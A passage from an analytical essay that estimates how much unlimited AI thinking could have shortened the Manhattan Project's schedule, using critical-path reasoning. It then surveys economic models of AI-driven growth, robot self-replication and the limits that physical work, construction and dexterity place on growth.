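| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | Early 1943 | – |
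| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | – | – |
| Clinton Laboratories, with the X-10 pilot reactor | 27 | 1% | February 1943 | November 1943 |
| S-50, thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% | 1944 | Winter 1944–45 |
| Everything else | 323 | 17% | – | – |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, points out that about 80% of the money went on producing the bomb material, although most accounts concentrate on Los Alamos. Los Alamos and other research together received 7.6%. If research took the same share of the schedule, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1.08, or a saving of a little over two months. However, research's share of the spending may understate its effect on the schedule.

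But Los Alamos was at work for about 28 of the 31 months. If we used that share instead, the formula would allow a tenfold speed-up, which is absurd because crews were building the plants for most of that time. Neither the cost of the thinking nor its duration measures how long the builders waited for it. The research budgets also leave out much of the thinking, since the engineers who designed the plants worked for industrial contractors.

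An early estimate of the schedule also proved more accurate than one of the cost. Roosevelt approved K-25 at an estimated construction cost of $100 million, and it cost about five times as much. But in December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The test took place 16 days after that period ended.

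### The critical path

Either a plutonium bomb or a uranium bomb would have been enough, so the date of the first one depended on the faster route. Plutonium was faster by three weeks. The July test used a plutonium bomb, and the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The plutonium route divides into six stages, with durations rounded to the nearest half month.

| Stage | Ended | Months |
|---|---|---|
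| Choosing a reactor design and a site, buying land, preparing to build | 27 August 1943 | 8 |
| Building the cooling-water plant, before work on the reactor itself | February 1944 | 5 |
| Building the reactor | 13 September 1944 | 7.5 |
| Loading uranium, starting the reactor, making the first plutonium | 25 December 1944 | 3.5 |
| Storing the fuel and separating the plutonium | 2 February 1945 | 1.5 |
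| Accumulating plutonium, making the bomb, preparing the test | 16 July 1945 | 5.5 |
| Total | | 31 |

A second chain of work, on the separation plants, ran alongside the reactor. In summer 1943 DuPont, the chemical company building Hanford, stopped work on these plants because it lacked workers and final blueprints. It moved its crews to the reactor, and at the end of the year the separation plants were still two huge holes in the ground. The first plant was ready in December 1944, the same month that the first fuel came out of the reactor.

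Counting months from Roosevelt's approval, the date of the test was therefore

test = later of (fuel out of the reactor, separation plant ready) + 7 months

The reactor and the separation plant were both ready in month 24, so the test came in month 31. Speeding up only one of them would have saved almost no time.

Los Alamos settled the uranium bomb's design in February 1945 and then waited more than five months for enough uranium, so better designers there would not have finished that bomb any sooner.

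### Which delays needed a physical sample

The best-known setbacks are the diffusion barrier, the reactor that shut itself down and the change of plutonium bomb design. More thinking could have helped with some of these more than others.

K-25 separated the two forms of uranium by pumping a gas through a porous barrier thousands of times, and at first nobody knew how to make a good enough barrier. According to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, the designers had planned the plant's layout by March 1943, but work made little progress because they could not finish the design without the barrier. The project chose a type of barrier in January 1944, but a full solution was not in sight until late that year. According to a plaque at Oak Ridge, transcribed in the Historical Marker Database's *K-25*, the research began in 1940 and took four years.

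Researchers could develop the barrier only by making and testing samples, and even after they found a promising type, too little of the factory's output met the specification. AI copies could have chosen better candidates, tested more of them in each round and traced the causes of defects sooner. That might have saved months, but each round would still have needed new material from the factory.

The first Hanford reactor started up on 27 September 1944. After three hours its power began to fall, and by the next evening it had stopped. Then it restarted by itself and repeated the cycle. The cause was xenon-135, a by-product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons and then decays. DuPont's engineers had installed many more fuel tubes than the physicists' design required, over the objections of scientists who thought the engineers too cautious. The operators filled the extra tubes, which gave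 the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

In 1942 physicists could have reasoned that some by-product might absorb neutrons, but they couldn't have reliably calculated how strongly this one would, so somebody had to measure it. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had run for more than ten months without anyone noticing the problem, though AI copies might have thought to look for it there. Reasoning could also have justified the spare tubes, which saved the schedule. Without them, the engineers might have had to rebuild a reactor that had taken seven and a half months to build.

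The change in the plutonium bomb's design followed a similar pattern. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor would probably contain a second form of the element, which would make Los Alamos's preferred design unworkable. The laboratory could not confirm this until it received plutonium from the pilot reactor in spring 1944. On 17 July it abandoned that design for a more difficult one that had started as a low priority.

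The laboratory needed a sample to settle the question, but not to prepare for a bad result. With unlimited thinkers, it could have worked on both designs at full strength from the beginning, as far as its machinists and test sites allowed. This would have saved less time than the abrupt change of design in July 1944 suggests. Los Alamos approved the new design in March 1945, and plutonium did not start arriving in quantity until May, so the change can't have delayed the July test by much more than two months.

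### A low and a high estimate

Every saving in the table is an assumption. The low figures apply if faster thinking removes only the most obvious waiting, and the high figures apply if it removes nearly all the waiting it plausibly could.

| Stage | Actual months | Low saving | High saving | What the high figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to start of construction | 8 | 2 | 5 | Crews start in late March 1943, soon after the army buys its first land |
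| Cooling-water plant | 5 | 1 | 3 | Drawings are always ready, and work on the reactor starts sooner |
| Reactor | 7.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Better sequencing saves a fifth of the time |
| Loading and first plutonium | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | The operators fill the extra tubes from the start |
| Storage and separation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Radioactive decay and chemistry set the pace |
| Accumulation, bomb and test | 5.5 | 0 | 2 | The bomb's design is ready before the plutonium |
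| Separation plant (parallel chain) | 24 | 2 | 6 | Construction doesn't stop in summer 1943 |

Five months is a lot to save before construction starts, but crews at Y-12 broke ground only 52 days after Roosevelt's approval, and Hanford's eight months included choosing among several ways to cool the reactor. The six months for the separation plant roughly equals the building time DuPont lost in the second half of 1943.

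With the high savings for all six stages, the test would take place eight months earlier, in about mid-November 1944. The reactor's fuel would come out in month 13, but the separation plant would not be ready until month 18. The last two stages would then take five months instead of seven, which puts the test in month 23. Adding up the savings for the six stages gives 13 months and a test in June 1944, but that total ignores the wait for the separation plant.

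In the low case, the fuel comes out in month 21, the plant is ready in month 22, and the last stages take seven months as before. The test comes in month 29, or mid-May 1945. Unlimited thinking would have saved between two and eight months, a speed-up of 1.07 to 1.35 times.

The high estimate also requires the reactor's fuel, aluminium-clad pieces of uranium called slugs, to be ready by late April 1944. In reality slugs were still scarce that summer, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN* compares them to the diffusion barrier as a component that could have stopped the whole process. Los Alamos would also need to finish the harder design by November 1944. The laboratory took about a year to get from its reorganisation in July 1944 to the test, so it would have had to begin the same effort in November 1943, when it was about eight months old and nobody had a sample of reactor-made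 plutonium.

To find out which assumption matters most, we can start from the high estimate and restore the historical delays one at a time.

| What goes back to its historical timing | Months saved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Start of construction at the reactor site | 8 |
| The xenon shutdown | 8 |
| Final preparation of the bomb | 6 |
| Supply of uranium slugs (September 1944) | 3.5 |
| Completion of the separation plant (December 1944) | 2 |

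The separation plant affects the result most, so the estimate depends less on physics than on whether DuPont could have found enough builders for two concrete buildings in the Washington desert. The start of construction offered the largest single saving on the reactor's chain of steps, but changing it alone makes no difference because the reactor would still be ready in time. The xenon shutdown doesn't matter either.

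DuPont stopped that work for lack of both blueprints and workers, and the records cited here don't show which shortage was worse. If the copies had supplied the blueprints on the first day but workers had still been scarce, the saving would be close to the low estimate. The army and DuPont had some control over the labor shortage. Thousands of workers came to Hanford in summer 1943, but many soon left because they lived in tents and barracks with nothing to do. Turnover fell after their employers raised pay and improved services. Good managers could have made those changes earlier, though higher pay at Hanford might have drawn workers away from other war industries.

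### Parallel ways of enriching uranium

The uranium route might have produced a bomb before the plutonium route did if the latter had stayed slow. In the winter of 1944–45 Oak Ridge was sending Los Alamos only enough enriched uranium for experiments, but by the end of July it had supplied enough for a bomb. Most of the material probably came from the last few months, when K-25 and S-50 were supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12 for final enrichment. The date of the uranium bomb therefore depended much more on when the plants began to work well together than on when Y-12 first ran.

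Suppose better-planned tests had produced a barrier in time for K-25 to start in August 1944 instead of February 1945, and the builders had kept up. The uranium bomb might then have been ready in early February 1945, six months early. That would be too late to change the high estimate, but it would matter if the separation plant at Hanford had stayed on its historical schedule. The uranium bomb would then have come first, a little over five months before the July test. The overall saving would have dropped from eight months to about five, compared with two months without the earlier barrier.

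Thermal diffusion, the process used at S-50, is the clearest case where more thought could have helped without waiting for new measurements. A government committee evaluated it in 1940. In 1942 Bush and his deputy James Conant concluded that it would take too long to make a major contribution, and a review in early 1943 rejected it as a replacement for gaseous diffusion. The physicist Philip Abelson continued the work for the navy.

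In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested a smaller role for thermal diffusion, in which it would slightly enrich uranium before the uranium went to Y-12. Earlier reviewers had mostly asked whether thermal diffusion could compete with the other methods, although it could have helped them. AI copies could have compared every combination of plants in 1943. The gain would have been limited, though, because S-50 took its steam from K-25's power plant, which builders started in May 1943 and had almost finished when Groves took up the idea. An earlier decision might have brought S-50 into use several months sooner, but the plant supplied only a small part of the final enrichment.

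Experts kept changing their minds about which method was best, and for good reasons, so even very good thinkers might not have been able to pick the best one and send everyone else to help build it. Doing so could have helped, since Y-12 and K-25 together took more than half the money, and even a few thousand of their builders could have eased the shortage at Hanford.

In December 1942 a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that Y-12's method could produce a useful amount of uranium. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it, and Y-12 looked like the only chance of a bomb by 1945. After the war, gaseous diffusion proved the most efficient of the wartime methods and replaced the others. DuPont had thought it unlikely that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945. These judgements changed because people built the plants and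 ran them. If a planner had cancelled K-25 and Y-12 in 1942, the project would have had plutonium in July 1944 but no working design for a plutonium bomb.

Some backups did prove unnecessary. The project built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, and never used the heavy water on a large scale. But the plants accounted for only 1% of the project's spending, so cancelling them would have freed few people. For these reasons the low estimate includes no gain from dropping methods, and the high estimate counts any transfer of workers to Hanford as part of the six months saved on the separation plant.

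### Would a complete blueprint have left four years of building?

The Manhattan Project took less than 31 months from approval, or 35 months from 13 August 1942, when it officially began according to the National Park Service. That includes all its wrong turns, and it had no blueprint to follow. An informal version of the case against fast AI-led projects holds that it would still have taken about four years if it had started with a complete blueprint and a list of every material and where to get it. The real project reaches four years only if we include research from 1941, which a blueprint would have made unnecessary.

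A complete blueprint is also more useful than unlimited thinking because it contains the results of experiments. It would include a working recipe for the barrier, the number of tubes the reactor needed and the plutonium design that worked. Suppose crews had started K-25's main buildings two months after approval, as they did at Y-12. At the historical pace, the plant would have started production 17 months later, and Oak Ridge would have had enough uranium for a bomb five and a half months after that. The total is about two years from approval. It could have been less if Groves had put all the builders on one route, which would have been safe if everyone knew in advance that it worked.

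So the claim overstates the building time by a factor of about two. But it is right that building would have taken most of the time. Even with every answer already known, the project would have needed about four-fifths of the 31 months it took.

### Signs that an estimate like this is wrong

Someone with enough authority can sometimes remove a delay that looks physical. Y-12 needed huge magnets, and copper for their coils was scarce in wartime, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and wound the coils with that. A cautious planner in 1942 might have allowed months for the copper shortage. Thermal diffusion had seemed too slow in 1942, but in 1944 Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with more than 20 times as many columns as Abelson's. The contractor needed longer, though the plant was almost complete that winter.

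So if a delay in the estimate depends on a shortage, the planner should check whether someone else had plenty of the material and what it would take to get it. If unlimited thinking had led Groves to more exchanges like the one for silver, even the high estimate of eight months might be too low. But the Manhattan Project already had very high priority for the nation's resources, so it probably had fewer such opportunities left than an ordinary project would.

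Another check is to look for construction crews that had to wait for designs. At Y-12, draughtsmen couldn't produce blueprints fast enough to keep up with construction, which shows that design work was holding up the builders. K-25 is harder to judge. Construction there started before the process design was complete, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. Much of the design time therefore overlapped with construction, and subtracting all of it would count the same months twice.

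Forecasts made before a project began can also reveal a bad estimate. When Bush predicted a bomb in the first half of 1945, he couldn't have known about the xenon or the plutonium samples. If those surprises had delayed the project by a year, his forecast should have been off by about a year, unless he had allowed for unknown trouble of that size. It was off by about two weeks, which is evidence against the claim that foreseeing the surprises would have produced a bomb in early 1944.

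A planner can make the opposite mistake of blaming every delay on a lack of will. In January 1943 Groves insisted that the first section of Y-12 be running by 1 July. He had the president's support and a high priority for supplies, but the section didn't start up until that autumn. Its tanks leaked and its magnets shorted out, and on 15 December Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer for cleaning.

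## What abundant thinking does to a whole economy, without and with robots

The Manhattan Project could take builders from other industries and borrow silver from the Treasury, but a whole economy has no outside source of workers or materials. If AI copies did the thinking work in every industry at once, total output would depend on how much more they could get out of the machines, buildings and manual workers the economy already had.

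### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers whatever people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers the rest. The physical sector includes some work that is mostly thought, such as surgery and classroom teaching, because someone has to be there in person.

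Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital: AI in the first, machines and buildings in the second. Workers move freely to wherever they produce more. Total output is then

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the constant-elasticity formula again, with physical output P as the scarce input, intelligence I in place of thinking, and τ (tau) as the weight on the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set ρ at −0.67, a mid-range estimate of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American factories. Their main simulations keep the stock of machines fixed, because capital grows by about 3% a year while the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months.

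With a negative ρ, output levels off however fast AI grows. If both sectors start at 1 and τ is 0.2, ten times as much intelligence raises output 4.4-fold, a thousand times as much raises it 10.5-fold, and no amount can raise it more than 11.2-fold.

The height of that ceiling is largely an assumption. Kording and Marinescu chose their value of τ to illustrate a pattern in wages. The other values they try, 0.1 and 0.35, put the ceiling at 32 and 4.8. The model gives a good reason to expect a limit, but an elevenfold rise in output would still transform any economy.

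As AI takes over intelligence work, people move into physical work. By the model's figures, moving the whole workforce there would more than triple the number of physical workers but raise physical output by only about 70%, because the workers would share the same machines. In the main simulation, which holds the amount of AI fixed, wages rise and then fall. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off.

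Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Information technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth at its peak, and Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Neither figure is a good guide to AI that could do a whole job, since people still did most of the thinking in both cases.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides the economy into many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines did every task but one infinitely well, the remaining task would still limit output. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, compared with 0.6 between Kording and Marinescu's two sectors, so a scarce task is harder to make up for with more of the others.

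To measure how much automation has mattered, they ask what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks. In this scenario, machines keep improving as fast as they really did, but people go on doing everything else. Productivity growth (the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

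The improving machines add so little because once the tasks they do are very cheap, further improvement hardly raises total output. If machines had improved without taking on new tasks, capital would have earned almost none of private business income by 2023, instead of 42%. In this account, most growth came from giving machines more tasks to do.

The 87% is uncertain, and it falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti, who call their results preliminary, estimated how many tasks machines did in each decade by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to label the tasks. If automation was half as fast as the tool reported, the method can no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, and the result largely disappears. Data on computers support the general idea without depending on those labels. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of income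 paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

The same reasoning gives a quick estimate of what unlimited thinking would add. If tasks that earn a share s of all income become infinitely productive, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work accounts for one third of GDP, or half of what labour earns. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 18% at the same σ.

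The same formula gives Kording and Marinescu's ceiling when s = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The difference between a gain of 18% and an elevenfold gain therefore comes from the values of s and σ.

| Share of income from thinking | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Four fifths | 2.0 times | 5.0 times | 11.2 times |

Thinking's share of income is easier to check than σ. Kording and Marinescu class about 30% of American workers as physical. If the other 70% earn average pay and labour receives two thirds of income, thinking's share is about 47%. Output would then rise to between 1.3 and 2.6 times its present level, depending on σ.

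The formula also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double in Jones and Tonetti's example, and the gain would be about 48% instead of 18%. A much larger gain would require more machines.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation speeding up both research and production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until the equations give infinite income around 2060, so some limit outside the model would stop the acceleration first. Even in that extreme case, growth does not explode until machines take over the last weak links.

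Critics mostly dispute when automation will come. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation sooner. An economy doubles in less than six years at 13%, and in less than three at 30%. A forecaster who accepts the whole theory of weak links could still expect either rate, depending on when they think machines will learn to do physical work.

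### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as the world would achieve in 100 years at recent rates. They use the same kind of research formula as Tadepalli, setting λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, to 0.75 and β, which describes how much harder ideas become to find, to 2.4.

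Research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, to make progress ten times as fast immediately. It then has to grow by 40% a year to sustain that pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches that of human researchers. That is about ten-million-fold in a decade, which by the formula would bring more than 300 years of progress.

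MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs experiments, equipment and manual work, so they give thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%. They conclude that a 10,000-fold increase in thinking would be enough. But their formula for combining the two inputs (the case r = 0) allows thinking to replace equipment without limit.

With the same weights and r = −0.4, thinking alone could raise effective research effort at most 20-fold if laboratories did not change. That is just short of the 21.5 needed for the initial jump and far short of 620. The argument therefore requires either that thinking replaces experiments more easily than labour replaces capital in manufacturing, or that laboratories also grow quickly.

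They reply that AI could plan experiments with the care that millions of years of human work would allow, and that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and later staff them with robots. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply most of a century's worth of progress. This last point may well be right, but fast average progress doesn't mean that a new engine would be developed quickly.

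They also consider a version, suggested by Trammell, in which every tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase would then make progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that under this assumption, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

The forecast is about knowledge, whereas Jones and Tonetti's 18% is about output, so both could be right for a time. AI copies might design a hundred new machines in a year, but output would rise only after somebody built them.

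### Binder's input-output method

The low estimates assume that the supply of physical work hardly grows, which would no longer hold with robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced people paid $30 an hour. Factories could then make robot workers as well as machines, and the question becomes how fast an economy can reproduce itself.

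Binder's method starts from what each industry needs. An imaginary economy with two industries, machines and electricity, shows how it works.

| Industry | Output per year | Machines it needs as equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 machines, using 100 units of electricity | 50 |
| Electricity | 100 units | 75 |

This economy needs 125 machines to make 100 new ones a year. If 10% of its machines wear out each year, 12.5 of the new ones replace them and 87.5 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at 70% a year (87.5/125). If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in about a year.

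The two industries have to stay in proportion. If the economy has too many power stations and too few machine factories, the spare electricity is useless until somebody builds more factories. In a real economy the same balance has to hold for every industry at once:

output = materials and services that industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

Binder takes these quantities from US government tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and adds the robots and computer chips needed to replace each industry's workers. Binder then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, which is a doubling of physical output roughly every year. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would barely change the result.

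Today's economy grows far more slowly than a robot economy would because factories are useless without workers. Binder points out that people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If a robot economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour.

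Input-output tables have a good record for this kind of question. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy he was projecting wasn't growing by 100% a year. The tables also average over whole industries, so they can fail to show a shortage of one particular product. ASML's lithography machines, for example, are a small part of spending on machinery, but chipmakers can't replace them with other machines of the same value.

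### Why the first doubling takes longer

An economy built to serve consumers can't start growing at that rate, because it has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that would make them. Binder therefore models the transition industry by industry and finds that electricity output doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Electricity is a good measure because every industry needs it. It is also slow to expand, since the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment.

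The time depends on how much output goes into new capital and how long that capital takes to start working. The model gives these times for the first doubling of electricity output, if factories run around the clock.

| Delay before new capital works | Half of output reinvested | 30% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Half a year | 4.3 years | 5.3 years |
| One year | 5.8 years | 6.7 years |

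The delay is an average over all the materials in a building. Builders add them gradually, so the delay is about half the construction time, and a half-year delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Chip factories take two or three years, and large power plants have typically taken about five. The estimate of four to five years therefore assumes faster construction than today's, which AI planning and robots working at night might achieve. At today's pace, six or seven years seems more realistic.

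Delays also slow later growth. In the two-industry example, a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 1 year to 1.3 years, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 2.2 years. The doubling time increases by less than the delay because many factories are under construction at once.

In the short run, the boom could make ordinary projects slower. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. A town that wanted a new bridge, for example, might have to wait for cranes that were being used to build robot factories.

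### Forethought's later stages

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to go through three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots run factories that build more robots and factories. Finally, very small machines, similar to Drexler's assemblers, do the building. Forethought argues that smaller machines could reproduce faster, as bacteria reproduce faster than animals.

For the second stage, Forethought also estimates that the first doubling would take about a year. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, so they could reproduce that capital in roughly two years. Better management by AI might shorten that time by a factor of two to four, while construction delays would lengthen it.

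A second estimate begins with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, which means it pays for itself in five months. Because robot makers would also have to build new factories, the doubling time rises to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then lowers it to about one year.

This agreement with Binder is weaker support than it appears, because Binder helped suggest the first of these methods to Forethought. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example with slower growth. If automated factories take two years to reproduce themselves and three quarters of them build more factories, their number doubles every two and a half years. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

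The larger disagreement is about what happens next. Binder holds technology fixed, whereas Forethought expects each generation of robots to be easier to make, so that the growth rate doubles once the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first nine doublings would take just over five years and the next would take about six and a half weeks. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, it would take nearly nine years to fall to six and a half weeks.

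Forethought considers doublings in days or weeks possible because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But rats eat food that is already there, while an economy has to build its own power stations. If new machines still took half a year to start working, the two-industry economy would have to produce about 90 times the value of its machinery every year to double in six and a half weeks, compared with 0.8 times in the example. Construction would have to become much faster too, so doubling times of days or weeks are best treated as a limit on what biology shows to be possible.

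### Whether AI that can do remote work can run robots

All these growth rates require machines that can do physical work without people. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because remote work already demands spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled work under competent control. Robots may not need hands as good as ours, since amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

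The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much more doubtful. He argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity, and that humanoid robots won't learn it by today's methods. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and most developers don't try to reproduce what those receptors sense.

People with numbed fingertips become clumsy but can still pick things up, so touch isn't essential for every task. It matters most when workers can't see what they're doing, such as when they fasten a connector inside a cabinet. Designers could avoid some of that work in new factories, but old equipment would still require it.

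Results from recent robots partly support both sides. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid's whole body and can adapt to a new robot in a few hours. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, one robot with fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, and 40% of attempts to close a ziplock bag.

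People line up a bulb's thread largely by feel when they screw it in, so the gap fits Brooks's argument. Imprecise control could also explain the gap, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

A low success rate matters less if the robot can detect its failures and try again. At 36% per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time if the robot didn't break the bulb. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a companion model judged when a step was complete, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy.

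Simpler handling looks more promising. According to Humanoid Guide, a robot with grippers instead of fingered hands succeeded in about 74% of general pick-and-place tests. At that rate, it would complete five operations in a row only about 22% of the time.

The best evidence for Binder's premise comes from large language models, which were not built specifically for robots. Binder notes that they already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, though they supply only high-level control, which is easier than moving fingers precisely. For finer movements, developers train models on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and these models can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers.

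None of these systems can do every remote job, so their failures don't refute a claim about AI that could. The failures do suggest that factories will automate lifting, sorting and packing well before wiring and repairs, so people would still be doing the wiring and repairs when growth began.

Limited computing power could also delay the automation of physical work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22% a year. Under these assumptions, physical automation arrives about 80 years after cognitive automation. But Chan and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, which would shorten the delay to seven years.

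### Tasks, resources, adoption and regulation

Engineers may be unable to automate some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could help with that one. By then, engineers would probably have automated that task too.

How much output can grow depends on how much of the work people still have to do. In Binder's own breakdown of industrial work, about a third requires movement and dexterity. If people had to keep doing all of that third, output could only triple, which is less than two doublings. The reply also assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which could take years if it is skilled repair work.

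Mineral scarcity is a weaker objection. Mining makes up about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Copper ore is getting poorer, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment then has to be somewhat larger. Oil is a more serious problem, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

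At today's production costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. It would still have room to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would supply 100 times the energy used today. But if energy use doubled every year, it would reach even that level in less than seven years.

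Companies may also be slow to adopt the technology. Binder expects this to delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. AI workers might spread faster than earlier inventions, because a firm could employ them much as it employs new staff. A delay of a few years matters little to whether the explosion happens, but it could decide whether robots build a factory that is due to open in three years.

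Regulation could slow the spread of robots or keep them out of some places. Binder thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, because any country that allowed robots would become much richer and stronger than its neighbours, and even if the United States and China agreed to a halt, they would still have to restrain every other country.

But a permissive country would still need parts from abroad. If the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them agreed to restrict exports, the permissive country would have to use older chips or spend years developing its own. The restrictions would work only while the agreement lasted, and the reward for breaking it would increase every year.

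### Growing output and delivering one new machine

Binder's growth rate measures how quickly an economy can multiply machines that engineers already know how to make. The date of the first working example of a new machine depends on that machine's critical path. If a new kind of power station takes three years to build, the first one will open three years after work begins, even in an economy that doubles its output every year. By then, the economy will be able to build eight times as many stations at once as it could at the start.

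Growth in factory output shortens queues, even if each turbine takes as long to make as before. If GE Vernova's turbine output doubled every year from today's 20 GW, the 125 GW expected in its queue would take about 2.4 years to clear, compared with 4.7 years under the company's own expansion plans.

Robots could also speed up the development of a new machine by working through the night and by building enough test rigs that no sample had to wait. In the 60-month example project, instant design leaves 12 months of testing and 24 months of building. If robots doubled the pace of building, the project would take 24 months, and an economy doubling every year would quadruple its output in that time. More robots could not shorten a test that had to run for the full 12 months to show how parts wear.

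Once the first machine works, factories can switch to making more of them, so production can grow much faster than the whole economy. In Binder's model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity output takes about four years to double.
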